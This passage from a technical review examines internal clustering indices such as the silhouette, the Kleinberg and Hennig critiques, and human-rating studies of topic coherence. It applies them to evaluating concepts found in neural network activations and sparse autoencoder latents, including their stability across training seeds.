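Low values are good. They occur when clusters are compact and their centres lie far apart.

The Calinski-Harabasz index works with squared distances. *B* is the sum, over all points, of the squared distance from the point's cluster centre to the centre of the whole dataset. *W* is the sum of the squared distances from the points to their own cluster centres. With *n* points,

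$$CH = \frac{B/(K-1)}{W/(n-K)}$$

High values are good. Adding clusters almost always makes *W* smaller, and the divisors partly compensate for this.

The Dunn index divides the smallest distance between two points in different clusters by the largest distance between two points in the same cluster. Higher values indicate better clustering. A high value requires a clear gap around every cluster, so a single stray point can lower the score sharply.

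The gap statistic compares the clustering with clusterings of data that have no structure. A researcher computes the total spread within clusters, *W*ₖ, then generates many datasets by scattering points uniformly, runs the same algorithm on each and computes the same spread. The gap is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(K) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\log W_K^{(r)} - \log W_K$$

where *R* is the number of uniform datasets. A large positive value means that the real data form tighter clusters than uniform data would.

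The other four scores are easy to compute for the rectangle and the square:

| Index | Rectangle, left-right | Rectangle, top-bottom | Square, either split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette (high is good) | 0.90 | −0.45 | 0.17 |
| Davies-Bouldin (low is good) | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Calinski-Harabasz (high is good) | 200 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Dunn (high is good) | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

All four indices give the left-right split a better score on the rectangle but not on the square. Using several indices therefore does not protect against a bad choice of scale.

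Researchers mostly use these indices to choose the number of clusters. They run the clustering algorithm with *K* = 2, 3, 4 and so on and keep the *K* with the highest silhouette, Calinski-Harabasz or Dunn value, or the lowest Davies-Bouldin value. *Comparing clusterings and numbers of clusters* (Akhanli and Hennig, 2020) points out that such indices have no useful value for *K* = 1. Choosing *K* this way therefore always results in at least two clusters, even for a shapeless cloud of points.

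The gap statistic is defined for *K* = 1, so it can indicate that the data has no separate clusters. The usual rule picks the smallest *K* whose gap is at most one standard error below the gap for *K* + 1. But the statistic compares the data with uniform data, and Hennig warns that outliers, skewed distributions or curved shapes can make a dataset look clustered by comparison with such a simple model, even when it contains no meaningful groups.

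The best index depends on the test. Chicco and colleagues fixed the number of clusters at two, made the data gradually easier or harder to separate, and checked whether each index moved in the right direction. The silhouette and Davies-Bouldin indices did so most reliably, but the main tests covered only two convex clusters, meaning clusters without hollows or bends. Degen and colleagues summarise two much larger comparisons, one with 40 indices on 1,080 synthetic datasets and another with 30 indices on 720 synthetic and 20 real ones. No index was best everywhere in either comparison.

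### Many dimensions and a few dominant directions

Activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and in such spaces the distances between points tend to be similar. Small random differences in each dimension add up to a large distance between any two points, so the difference that separates two clusters becomes a tiny part of the total.

A simple calculation shows how much this affects the silhouette. Take two round clusters with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 6 apart. A cut halfway between the centres puts only about one point in 740 on the wrong side, however many dimensions there are. In *d* dimensions, the average squared distance is 2*d* within a cluster and 2*d* + 36 between clusters, so the silhouette is roughly

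$$s \approx 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2d}{2d + 36}}$$

The average silhouette is about 0.68 in 2 dimensions, 0.08 in 100 and 0.009 in 1,000. A common rule of thumb calls an average above 0.7 strong, above 0.5 reasonable and above 0.25 weak. The clusters in 1,000 dimensions fall far below even the weak threshold, although a single cut separates them almost perfectly.

One can compare the score with an upper bound for the dataset instead of a fixed threshold. *An upper bound of the silhouette validation metric for clustering* (Sträng and Dinh, 2025) computes this bound before any clustering takes place. For each point, the method sorts the distances to all other points and tries every possible cluster size. For a cluster of three, for example, the smallest possible *a* is the average distance to the two nearest points, and *b* can't exceed the average distance to the rest. The highest resulting silhouette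 over all sizes is the point's upper bound, and the average of these bounds over all points is the upper bound for the dataset.

For the rectangle, the ceiling is 0.90, so no clustering can beat the left-right split. For the square, it is 0.29, though no clustering scores above 0.17, because the best arrangement for one point is bad for another. Sträng and Dinh argue that a score of 0.29 is practically optimal if the ceiling is 0.30. Knowing the ceiling helps when comparing datasets, since a low score may reflect the data rather than a bad clustering. The ceiling doesn't show whether the clusters mean anything. Computing it also requires the distance between every pair of points, and a million tokens have about 500 billion pairs, so in practice a researcher would have to work with a sample.

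Distances between points in high dimensions tend to bunch together when all directions have a similar spread. When a few directions have a much larger spread, they largely determine the distances. Suppose an activation has 768 coordinates, one with a standard deviation of 50 and the others with a standard deviation of 1. The first coordinate then accounts for over three quarters of the average squared distance. Clusters that differ in this coordinate will have high silhouette scores even if it only reflects something trivial, such as a token's position in the text. Clusters that differ only in the other coordinates will tend to score close to 0.

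A researcher could rescale the data so that every direction has the same spread, but this gives directions that contain only noise as much weight as the rest, and the bunching returns. The researcher could instead use principal component analysis to keep only the directions with the most variance. Hennig objects that variance has no necessary connection with clusters, so this can throw away the directions in which the clusters differ. Each option can give a different silhouette for the same candidate concept, and the researcher can't tell from the scores which option was right.

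### Long, curved and nested clusters

The silhouette uses the average distance to all points in a cluster, so it favours round clusters. In a long, thin cluster, points at one end are far from those at the other, which makes *a*, the average distance within the cluster, large even if the cluster has no gaps. Cutting such a cluster into shorter pieces often improves the score.

Teng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?*, tested the score on three nested rings of 200 points each. Anyone who looks at a plot sees three groups, but choosing the number of clusters by the highest silhouette gave 15, because thinner rings and short arcs have smaller internal distances. Other indices have the same weakness; Chicco and colleagues cite a survey in which all 22 indices performed poorly on irregularly shaped clusters.

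A concept that varies by degree, such as the brightness of a scene, might form a long band of points in a network's activations. An index that gives higher scores to round clusters would then rate a split into "dark", "medium" and "bright" above one cluster for the whole band.

Some indices avoid the problem by ignoring the overall size of a cluster. *Cluster validation by measurement of clustering characteristics relevant to the user* (Hennig, 2017) defines one that finds the widest gap inside any cluster. A complete ring scores well because it has only small gaps. The paper also describes measures that check whether density falls steadily from the middle of a cluster outwards and whether the borders run through sparse regions. These measures depend less on clusters being round, but density is hard to estimate in many dimensions, where points are sparse almost everywhere.

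### When one cluster is much larger than the others

Many concepts are rare. A model may need a concept for legal citations even if only one passage in 10,000 contains a citation. Rare concepts tend to form small clusters, and a large cluster nearby can lower the silhouette scores of their points by making *b* small. These points also contribute little to an average over the whole dataset.

Teng and colleagues used simulations to measure the effect of unequal group sizes. Their networks are sets of points joined by links, not neural networks. Each had 240 or 600 points in three or eight groups, with links more likely within a group than between groups. The distance between two points was 0 if they were linked and 1 otherwise. In the unequal versions, the largest group held 80% of the points in networks with three groups and 65% in networks with eight. For each setting, they generated 200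 networks, clustered each one with every *K* from 2 to 20, and kept the *K* with the highest average silhouette.

The table gives the share of runs that found the right number of groups in networks of 600 points, where two points in the same group had a 40% chance of being linked.

| Chance of a link between groups | 3 equal groups | 3 unequal groups | 8 equal groups | 8 unequal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
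| 5% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 15% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 100% | 71% | 100% | 0% |
| 25% | 100% | 16% | 5% | 0% |

With equal groups, the silhouette worked almost perfectly until the groups became hard to separate. With unequal groups it mostly failed, even when they were easy to separate, because merging the small groups usually raised the average. In the unequal setting where it succeeded 71% of the time, the clusters matched the true groups poorly. Teng and colleagues measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance-level agreement, and the median was only 0.29. The highest success rate in any unequal setting was 77%, and the clusters there were also poor.

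Small samples caused failures even with equal groups. In a test with eight groups, a 30% chance of a link within groups and a 5% chance between them, the silhouette gave the right number of groups in all runs with 600 points but in only 3% of runs with 240. It could also fail when a single pair of groups was similar. Another test used three equal groups, with a 60% chance of a link within groups and a 5% chance between them, except for one pair with a 40% chance of a link between its two groups. The silhouette gave three groups in every run with 600 points and in none with 240.

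Teng and colleagues also tested networks in which every pair of points had a link of varying strength, between 0.5 and 1 within groups. These are more like activations than networks whose links are simply present or absent, because the distance between two activations can take many values. When the links between groups were all weaker than 0.5, the silhouette gave the right number of groups and a perfect clustering in every run, even when one group held 80% of the points. When the strengths overlapped, it often merged the small groups, and with a large overlap it broke up the big one. Unequal sizes are therefore much less of a problem when the clusters are cleanly separate, but researchers are usually trying to find out whether the concepts in a real neural network are that separate.

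Averaging by cluster solves part of the problem. Suppose 980 points in one cluster have a silhouette of 0.6 and 20 points in another have −0.2. The average over points is 0.58, which hides the bad cluster, while the average of the two cluster means is 0.2. But this doesn't help a sound small cluster whose points score badly because a large one lies nearby. The Davies-Bouldin index also averages by cluster, but *An easy guide to the Davies-Bouldin index for unsupervised internal clustering evaluation* (Anfossi and Chicco, 2026) reports that it is sensitive to unequal cluster sizes, clusters that are not compact, and high-dimensional data.

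### Concepts that overlap

In their standard form, all these indices assume a partition, in which every point belongs to exactly one cluster. The k-means step in ACE produces one, since it assigns each image segment to a single centre. Sparse autoencoders do not produce a partition, since several latents can be active on the same token. In *Qwen-Scope*, 50 or 100 latents are active on every token, so a token belongs to many concepts at once.

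The simplest adaptation is to assign each token to its strongest latent. Hennig similarly assigns each object to its most probable cluster when a method returns probabilities. With 50 active latents per token, though, using only the strongest ignores the other 49. A latent that is often active but rarely the strongest would appear to have almost no members.

One could instead test each latent separately, with the tokens on which it fires as one cluster and all other tokens as the other. This gives a valid partition, but the score may be tiny. Suppose each activation is the sum of 50 latent directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other. The squared distance between two tokens is 100 if they share no latents and 98 if they share exactly one. If no two tokens share any other latent, the tokens on which the tested latent fires have a silhouette of 1 − √(98/100), or about 0.01. The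 latent is a real part of every activation in its cluster, yet it scores far below any usual threshold. It would score higher if its tokens also shared many other latents, so the silhouette partly measures how repetitive the examples are.

Statisticians have also developed versions of the silhouette for fuzzy clustering, in which a point can belong partly to several clusters. Sträng and Dinh list one among the silhouette's many extensions. One approach weights each point by the difference between its two largest memberships, so points shared equally between two clusters get zero weight. Another computes a point's silhouette as if it belonged to each cluster in turn, then averages these values, weighted by membership.

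Neither approach fits sparse autoencoders well. Fuzzy memberships normally add up to 1, so they describe uncertainty or a compromise between clusters. But a token can be fully French, fully part of a legal text and fully a verb at the same time. Fuzzy clustering would give it a membership of one third in each, and weighting by the difference between memberships would then give it zero weight.

Grouping the latents themselves by the angle between their directions does restore a partition. A silhouette score can then show whether the latents form families of similar directions. This may help find duplicates, but it doesn't show whether any one latent is valid.

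### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Given all these failures, one might hope for a better clustering method that needs no such choices. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved a limit on what any method can achieve. The theorem concerns clustering functions, which take the distances between a set of points and return a partition. It lists three properties that such a function might reasonably have:

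- *Scale invariance*: multiplying all distances by the same positive number does not change the partition.
- *Richness*: for every possible partition of the points, some set of distances makes the function return it.
- *Consistency*: if distances within the function's clusters shrink or stay the same, and distances between them grow or stay the same, the partition does not change.

No clustering function can satisfy richness, consistency and scale invariance together. By richness, there is a set of distances *d* for which the function puts every point in its own cluster. All pairs are then in different clusters, so by consistency the function must return the same partition whenever every distance is at least as large as in *d*. Any other set of distances can be multiplied by a number large enough that every distance exceeds the corresponding one in *d*, so the function must again put each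 point in its own cluster. By scale invariance, it must do the same for the original distances. It therefore returns this one partition for all distances, which contradicts richness.

The argument uses a partition that nobody would want, but excluding it would not make the three properties compatible. Kleinberg proved more generally that if a function with scale invariance and consistency returns a partition for one set of distances, it can never return a subdivision of that partition for any other set of distances between the same points.

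A clustering method can satisfy any two of the properties. Single linkage, which repeatedly joins the two closest groups, satisfies a different pair depending on when it stops. If it stops at a fixed number of clusters, it lacks richness. If it stops at a fixed distance, it lacks scale invariance, and if it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance in the data, it lacks consistency.

In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David (2008) reply that the contradiction comes largely from how Kleinberg states consistency. Their example has six good clusters, which can be pictured as three pairs. If the pairs move far apart while the distances within each pair stay the same, the six clusters are no worse than before, but three clusters now describe the data better. Kleinberg's axiom still requires the function to return six.

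Ackerman and Ben-David therefore apply the axioms to quality measures, which take a dataset and a clustering and return a score. Scale invariance now means that multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the score unchanged. Consistency means that tightening the clusters and moving them apart never worsens the score of that clustering, though another clustering may improve more. Richness means that every non-trivial clustering gets the best score for some set of distances. Ackerman and Ben-David prove that these requirements are compatible by giving a measure that meets all three. It divides each point's distance to the closest cluster centre by its distance to the second closest, then averages the ratios over all points.

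Sträng and Dinh report from earlier work that the silhouette has the first two properties. Multiplying all distances by a constant leaves the ratio of *a* to *b* unchanged, and a smaller *a* or a larger *b* can only raise the score. However, scale invariance applies only when all distances change by the same factor. Converting just one coordinate from millimetres to centimetres does not meet that condition, so the axiom does not rule out what happened to the rectangle.

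The reply holds for scores, but it doesn't produce an automatic clustering function with Kleinberg's three properties. A rule that always returns the highest-scoring clustering is itself a clustering function, so the theorem still applies to it. The theorem doesn't cover how well different scores perform, so Degen and colleagues go too far when they say it explains why no index does best in every comparison.

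The axioms also do little to separate good scores from bad ones. Ackerman and Ben-David describe an absurd measure that satisfies all three axioms even though it doubles its value unless two particular points are in the same cluster. They exclude it with a fourth axiom, which requires that the score not depend on the identity of the points, but they don't claim that the list is complete. Hennig observes that no widely used clustering method has lost its reputation by failing an axiom, because researchers questioned the axiom instead.

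### Hennig's case against a single true clustering

Hennig also rejects the assumption that a dataset has one true clustering for a good index to find. Some researchers use clustering to discover groups that exist independently of them, such as species. Others only want a convenient division, as a company might for its customers. Even when the aim is discovery, the data can't determine which groups count. Men and women are real categories, but their answers to an attitude survey may not differ, let alone form two clusters. Social classes differ depending on whether one defines them by property, occupation, education or social contact.

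The data alone don't determine the number of clusters either. One approach assumes that every cluster follows a bell-shaped distribution and estimates how many such distributions the data contain. This estimate grows without limit as the dataset grows, because real data never fit the assumption exactly, and with more data an estimator can detect smaller deviations and add clusters to account for them. In Hennig's view, an index for choosing the number of clusters defines the best number rather than discovering one that already exists.

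This argument may be weaker for neural networks than for customers or social classes. Some differences between activations affect a network's later layers and others don't, which gives a reason, independent of anyone's purpose, to prefer one grouping. But an index computed only from the activations doesn't take those effects into account.

Hennig proposes measuring several qualities separately, including the average distance within clusters, the separation at the borders, the widest gap inside a cluster, how well the centres represent their points, and how even the cluster sizes are. These qualities can conflict. Akhanli and Hennig give the example of a spread-out group of points with no gaps. It should stay whole if the goal is to recognise shapes, but it should be split if the goal is to find images very similar to a given one, because its members can be far apart. ACE shows people the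 40 segments closest to each centre, so it needs centres that represent their clusters well. A researcher who wants to know whether a network has a distinct category for police vans would care more about gaps.

The user gives each quality a weight and ranks the clusterings by the weighted average of their scores. Raw scores aren't comparable across measures, since on the same dataset one measure may vary between 0.90 and 0.95 and another between 0.1 and 0.8. Hennig therefore generates many random clusterings of the same data, for instance by picking random points as centres and assigning every other point to the nearest one. The spread of each measure over these clusterings shows how large a difference must be to be meaningful. People thus decide on the weights once, and the computer applies them to as many clusterings as necessary.

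Indices that seem to need no human judgment about what makes a clustering good usually have that judgment built in. For example, the entropy of the cluster sizes is highest when all clusters are equally large. Chicco and colleagues treat low entropy as a sign of a good clustering, while Hennig treats high entropy as good for uses in which clusters should have similar sizes. A division into two equal halves therefore gets the worst possible score under Chicco and colleagues' interpretation and the best possible score under Hennig's.

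## Do cluster and coherence scores agree with human ratings?

Chicco and colleagues and Hennig can interpret the same entropy in opposite ways because they want different things from a clustering. Someone who wants concepts that people understand can choose between scores by computing them for a set of candidates, collecting human judgments of the same candidates, and checking how well each score matches the judgments. Researchers have done this longest for text, but their studies concern lists of words and groups of documents, so they apply to neural activations only by analogy.

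### Better predictions, less readable topics

A topic model is an algorithm that finds recurring themes in a collection of documents. Each theme, or topic, is a list of words with their probabilities, and each document is a mixture of topics. Researchers used to compare topic models mainly by held-out likelihood, which measures how well a model fitted to some of the documents predicts the words in the others. Like explained variance for a sparse autoencoder, this score measures how well the whole model fits the data and doesn't show whether people can understand a particular topic.

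In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) checked whether models with better likelihood also had more readable topics. They fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 and 150 topics each, and had eight crowd workers do every task. In one task, workers saw a topic's five most probable words mixed with one word from elsewhere and tried to pick out the intruder, so guessing would be right 17% of the time. In the other, they read a document's title and opening sentences and picked which of four topics did not belong to it.

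The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, had the best likelihood in three of the six combinations of corpus and number of topics, and did best on a second measure of prediction in five. But its topics generally scored worst on both of the tasks people did. Across all the fitted models, Chang and colleagues found that accuracy on the intruder test tended to fall as likelihood rose.

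The downward trend may have other causes. Adding topics usually improved likelihood, but the narrower topics that result may be harder for people. Chang and colleagues also suggest that the correlated topic model's intruders were harder to spot because they could come from closely related topics. Laina and colleagues' experiment with neighbouring clusters shows how much that can matter. The study is therefore good evidence against using likelihood as a stand-in for readability, but weaker evidence that better likelihood makes topics less readable.

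The workers' mistakes could also be informative. One topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had assigned it to the topic. An automatic measure of similarity between the words' dictionary meanings did little to predict such failures, and its correlation with accuracy was only 0.11.

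### Coherence scores against two human tasks

After these results, researchers turned to coherence scores, which measure how often a topic's top words occur near each other in a large reference collection of text. The standard one is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words it is

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i, w_j)}$$

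where *P* is the share of short stretches of text, typically ten words long, that contain the word or both words. Suppose two words each occur in 1% of these stretches. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.01% and score 0. If they occur together in 0.5%, they score 0.74. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

NPMI became standard because studies of older topic models had found that it correlated with human judgments. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 papers that introduced neural topic models. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none had asked people to judge the topics.

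Hoyle and colleagues then ran the missing comparison on one classical model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), and two neural ones, D-VAE and ETM. They fitted each model with 50 topics to Wikipedia and to *New York Times* articles. At least 15 crowd workers judged each topic on each of two tasks. In the rating task, they saw the topic's top ten words and scored how related the words were on a three-point scale. In the intruder task, they saw five of the top ten words and one intruder.

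D-VAE had clearly the highest NPMI, followed by LDA. The human results had no such clear winner, since D-VAE did better on the intruder test but LDA got better ratings. A researcher who wanted to pick the model that people find more coherent would therefore first have to decide which task to use as the measure of coherence.

For individual topics, NPMI and a second coherence score, *C*ᵥ, computed with several reference collections, had correlations with the average human scores of 0.17 to 0.45 for the intruder test and 0.28 to 0.48 for the ratings. Noise among the workers explains little of these low correlations. One worker's scores correlated with the average of the others' at 0.75, which for groups of 15 implies a maximum achievable correlation above 0.95. Model selection may explain some of it. For each model type, Hoyle and colleagues tried 164 settings and kept the one with the highest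 NPMI, as developers commonly do, and a score tends to become a worse guide once people have selected for it.

The topics on which people and NPMI differed most show what the score was missing:

| Some of the topic's words | NPMI | Average rating (out of 3) | Workers who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, earns, otc, nyse | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| condolences, mourns, heartfelt, esteemed | 0.38 | 2.60 | 23% |
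| bedroom, bath, taxes, broker | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, uninsured | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, officials | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

The first three topics come from company results, death notices and property listings in the *New York Times*. They are real regularities in the newspaper, and NPMI correctly detected them. In the terms used for neural concepts, they are present, but many readers did not recognise them. Medicare and hospitals, by contrast, are obviously related, but writers don't often mention them within ten words of each other.

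The first two rows also show that the human tasks can give conflicting results for the same topic. Most workers spotted the intruder, the word that did not belong, among the stock market abbreviations, though they rated the abbreviations as poorly related. They rated the words of condolence as closely related but mostly failed to find the intruder.

Unfamiliar words explained part of the disagreement between automatic scores and human ratings. Workers said they knew the words more than 90% of the time for LDA and ETM but only about 70% for D-VAE. Topics with higher coherence scores also tended to have less familiar words (a correlation of −0.29). When Hoyle and colleagues removed the answers of workers who did not know the words, D-VAE's human scores rose substantially, but the automatic scores still exaggerated the differences between models.

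To measure how often this would mislead a developer, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two sets of 50 topics from the pool and treated them as the output of two competing models. When a coherence score showed a significant difference between the sets, the human scores showed no meaningful difference in 19% to 48% of cases, depending on the score, the reference collection and the task. The opposite error was at least as common. When the coherence score showed no significant difference, the human scores did show one in 26% to 78% of cases. With the worst combinations, a developer would learn almost nothing about human judgment from the coherence score.

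### Philosophy articles and expert readers

Crowd workers may be the wrong judges of specialised topics. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) recruited ten philosophy students with training in philosophy of science to judge topics from 16,917 articles in that field's journals. They compared six methods, each with about 10, 25 and 50 topics. Five students did 330 intruder tests with four topic words and one intruder. The other five did a new task that tests whether topics are distinct from each other, in which they saw eight words and decided whether the words came from one topic or from two similar ones.

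The coherence score *C*ᵥ again did not match the intruder test. Top2Vec had the highest coherence of the six methods, between 0.72 and 0.80, but the lowest intruder accuracy, 69%. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence, between 0.52 and 0.62, but the highest accuracy, 90%. Both methods cluster documents by their embeddings (vectors that a network produces for whole texts), but they describe the clusters differently. Top2Vec lists the words whose vectors lie closest to the cluster's centre, while BERTopic lists words that are unusually frequent in its documents. Intruder accuracy may therefore reflect the choice of words as much as the quality of the clusters. Ratings of concepts found in activations also depend on the chosen examples.

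Prouteau and colleagues noticed afterwards that some methods had received easier intruders. Accuracy was slightly lower when the intruder was closer in meaning to the topic's words (a correlation of −0.15). Correcting for this difference in difficulty lowered BERTopic's accuracy by 1.35 percentage points and did not change the methods' ranking.

A simpler score, diversity, matched students' judgments better, though only partially. It is the number of different words across all the topics' top ten lists, divided by the total length of the lists. Top2Vec had almost perfect diversity, at 0.98 to 1.00, and students found its topics the easiest to tell apart. But for one clustering method, the version based on embeddings had lower diversity than the version based on word counts, even though students found its topics easier to tell apart.

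The human ratings were also a less reliable standard for one task than for the other. Agreement among the students, measured by Fleiss' kappa on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.69 for the intruder test, where the automatic score failed, but only 0.27 for telling topics apart, where the score seemed to succeed. Prouteau and colleagues also compare methods, not individual topics, and with only six methods, a single unusual one such as Top2Vec can make a score look very good or very bad.

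### Silhouette scores beside the ratings of 39 people

*Human-Interpretable Clustering of Short-Text Using Large Language Models* (Miller and Alexander, 2024) comes closer to the case of activations because it includes the silhouette score. Miller and Alexander used 38,639 short self-descriptions from Twitter users who had mentioned Donald Trump in September 2020. They made ten clusters with each of three methods: LDA, doc2vec (an older embedding method), and clustering of embeddings from MiniLM, a small language model. They added ten random groups as a fourth set.

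All 39 reviewers judged all 40 clusters without knowing where each came from. For each cluster, they saw its ten most frequent words and 20 sample bios, and tried to name it. They then rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in the name, how well the words fitted together, how well the bios fitted together, and how well the words summarised the bios. Miller and Alexander computed rank correlations between these scores and six automatic measures.

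The paper shows the correlations only as plots and calls them "generally poor". The cluster's width, or how widely its points are spread in MiniLM's embedding space, correlated most strongly with the ratings, followed by the silhouette score. Two coherence scores had little relation to the ratings, even those of coherence.

This verdict is probably too harsh. Miller and Alexander correlated each measure with one reviewer at a time. The average over all 39 reviewers had a high reliability of 0.90 to 0.93, but this implies only about 0.2 for a single reviewer. Even a perfect automatic score would correlate with a typical reviewer at only about 0.45. Averaging the reviewers first would have raised that maximum to about 0.95 and tested the silhouette more fairly.

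Miller and Alexander also list each cluster's silhouette and a measure of its distance from the others, so one can average them by method and compare the result with the reviewers' order:

| Source of the clusters | Reviewers' order | Average silhouette | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM embeddings | 1 | 0.032 | 0.237 |
| LDA | 2 | −0.029 | 0.064 |
| Random groups | 3 | −0.003 | 0.001 |
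| doc2vec | 4 | −0.018 | 0.012 |

Miller and Alexander write that almost all their measures rank the methods as people did, but the silhouettes don't support this. MiniLM had the highest silhouette, in line with the reviewers' ranking, but LDA had the lowest, below the random groups. Random groups all have roughly the same centre and spread, so their silhouettes are close to 0. LDA produced one compact cluster of Trump supporters and several broad ones. Points in a broad cluster can be closer on average to a compact neighbour than to each other, which makes their silhouettes negative. MiniLM's first place isn't strong evidence that silhouettes agree with human ratings, because Miller and Alexander measured all the distances in MiniLM's space.

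No cluster had a silhouette score above 0.16, so all 40 would fail the usual rule of thumb. Low scores are expected in a space with 384 dimensions, and Miller and Alexander found in synthetic data that even the true clusters score low when the points are widely spread.

The individual silhouette scores are more encouraging. Seven clusters scored above 0.02, and Miller and Alexander, who could look at more bios than the reviewers, could name all seven. The nine others they could name scored between −0.07 and 0.01, mixed in with the scores of the 24 they could not name. In this dataset, a relatively high silhouette score was a good sign that a cluster could be named, but a low one gave little indication either way. The cut-off of 0.02 was chosen after looking at the results, however, so it would need a test on new data. The reviewers also struggled to name two of the seven clusters, one of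 bios full of emojis and one of bios about Twitter itself.

The emoji cluster had the third-highest silhouette score, but most people did not understand it from 20 examples. Its members share a style rather than a subject, which people reading for a subject can easily miss. Whether the score or the reviewers were wrong depends on whether the claim is that the cluster exists in MiniLM's embeddings, which it clearly does, or that people can understand it from examples.

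### Concepts from a network's activations

The text studies could overstate or understate how well internal criteria for activations agree with human ratings. A coherence score uses a large collection of human writing, which contains a lot of information about which things people associate with each other. If correlations with human ratings stay below 0.5 even with that information, a score computed from activations alone might do worse. But activations reflect what a network has learned about meaning, and in Miller and Alexander's study the two measures computed from embeddings came closer to human ratings than word co-occurrence did.

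Coherence scores can also be applied directly to neural concepts. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) describes making a concept highly active in a language model's hidden layer while keeping the others low, collecting the words the model then assigns the highest probability, and scoring them like the top words of a topic. The paper recommends this for filtering large numbers of concepts when human evaluation is impractical, but warns that coherence may not cover everything that makes a concept readable. Hoyle and colleagues' examples suggest that such a filter could make mistakes, such as keeping a concept for stock market abbreviations and discarding one for city government.

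Human tests of activation clusters mostly compare methods with each other. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced CLVQ-VAE, which learns 400 vectors and assigns each token's activation to one of them. It trains the vectors so that the assigned ones help predict the activations in a later layer. The baseline was ordinary hierarchical clustering of activations into 400 groups.

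Garg and colleagues used 19 film reviews that a model had classified as positive or negative. For each review, they found the word that contributed most to the model's answer and made a word cloud from the other words assigned to the same concept. Fourteen annotators saw only the word clouds and had to guess the model's answers and say how confident they were.

| | Clustering | CLVQ-VAE |
|---|---|---|
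| Guesses that matched the model's answer | 54% | 78% |
| Agreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.59 | 0.864 |
| Average confidence (1 to 10) | 5.98 | 8.44 |

For clustering, annotators agreed with each other moderately well, so they often saw the same thing in a word cloud, but their guesses matched the model's answers barely more often than chance. This may be because Garg and colleagues deliberately included about as many reviews that the model had misclassified as ones it had classified correctly. A word cloud that perfectly conveyed a review's true sentiment would therefore match the model's answer only about half the time. The clusters may have been understandable but uninformative about the model's mistakes. Either way, agreement between raters doesn't show that they understood what the model is doing.

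CLVQ-VAE did much better, but on a small sample. The annotators nearly always agreed on each word cloud, so their 266 guesses contain little more information than 19 independent ones. The gap between 78% and 54% then amounts to about five reviews.

This experiment also does not test the silhouette, because it compares two ways of extracting concepts rather than a score with a human rating. The human experiments on ACE and those by Laina and colleagues do not test it either. There is therefore very little evidence on whether a silhouette-type index predicts human ratings of activation clusters, even though the index is easy to compute and people have already judged many such clusters.

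Researchers who still have the activations behind those judgments could make the comparison without recruiting anyone. The clusters would need to vary widely in quality, unlike ACE's, nearly all of which people found easy. The sample would also need to be large. If the correlation in a sample of 40 clusters is 0.4, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.63, so the score could be nearly useless or fairly good. With the same correlation in 200 clusters, the interval would run from about 0.28 to 0.51.

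## Stability across training runs

A silhouette score describes a single extraction. Repeating the extraction gives another internal criterion, because a concept that is present in the activations should turn up again and an accident of one run should not. This test doesn't depend on how round a cluster is or how many latents are active at once, so it avoids several of the problems that make cluster indices hard to apply to sparse autoencoders.

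An SAE starts training from random weights, and a number called the seed determines which ones. To measure stability, researchers train several SAEs on the same activations, changing only the seed. They then check whether each latent in one SAE also appears in the others.

### Matching latents and counting reappearances

An SAE's latents have no meaningful order, so latent 12 of one run may correspond to latent 9,000 of another. Researchers match latents across runs by comparing their directions, usually the columns of the decoder matrix. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

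The simplest method takes the best match, which for each latent of run A is the latent of run B with the highest similarity. Two latents of A can then have the same partner. One-to-one matching prevents this by giving every latent a partner of its own and choosing the pairs with the highest total similarity, which a procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Suppose each run has two latents with these similarities:

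| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

B1 is the best match for both latents of A, so the average best match is 0.85. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because those pairs add up to 1.4 and the other two add up to only 1.1. The average is then 0.70.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose this one-to-one average as a standard measure of consistency. They call it the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two runs with *n* latents each and directions *a*ᵢ and *a*′ⱼ,

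$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\langle a_i,\,a'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a'_{\pi(i)}\rVert}$$

where π runs over all one-to-one matchings. The absolute value makes opposite directions count as a match.

PW-MCC describes a whole set of latents. To judge a single latent, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimate its reappearance probability, which is the chance that a new run contains a similar latent. They take one run as the anchor, compare it with *N* others, and count the runs in which the best match reaches a threshold θ:

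$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Bigl\{\max_j \cos\bigl(e_i^{(0)},\,e_j^{(k)}\bigr) \ge \theta\Bigr\}$$

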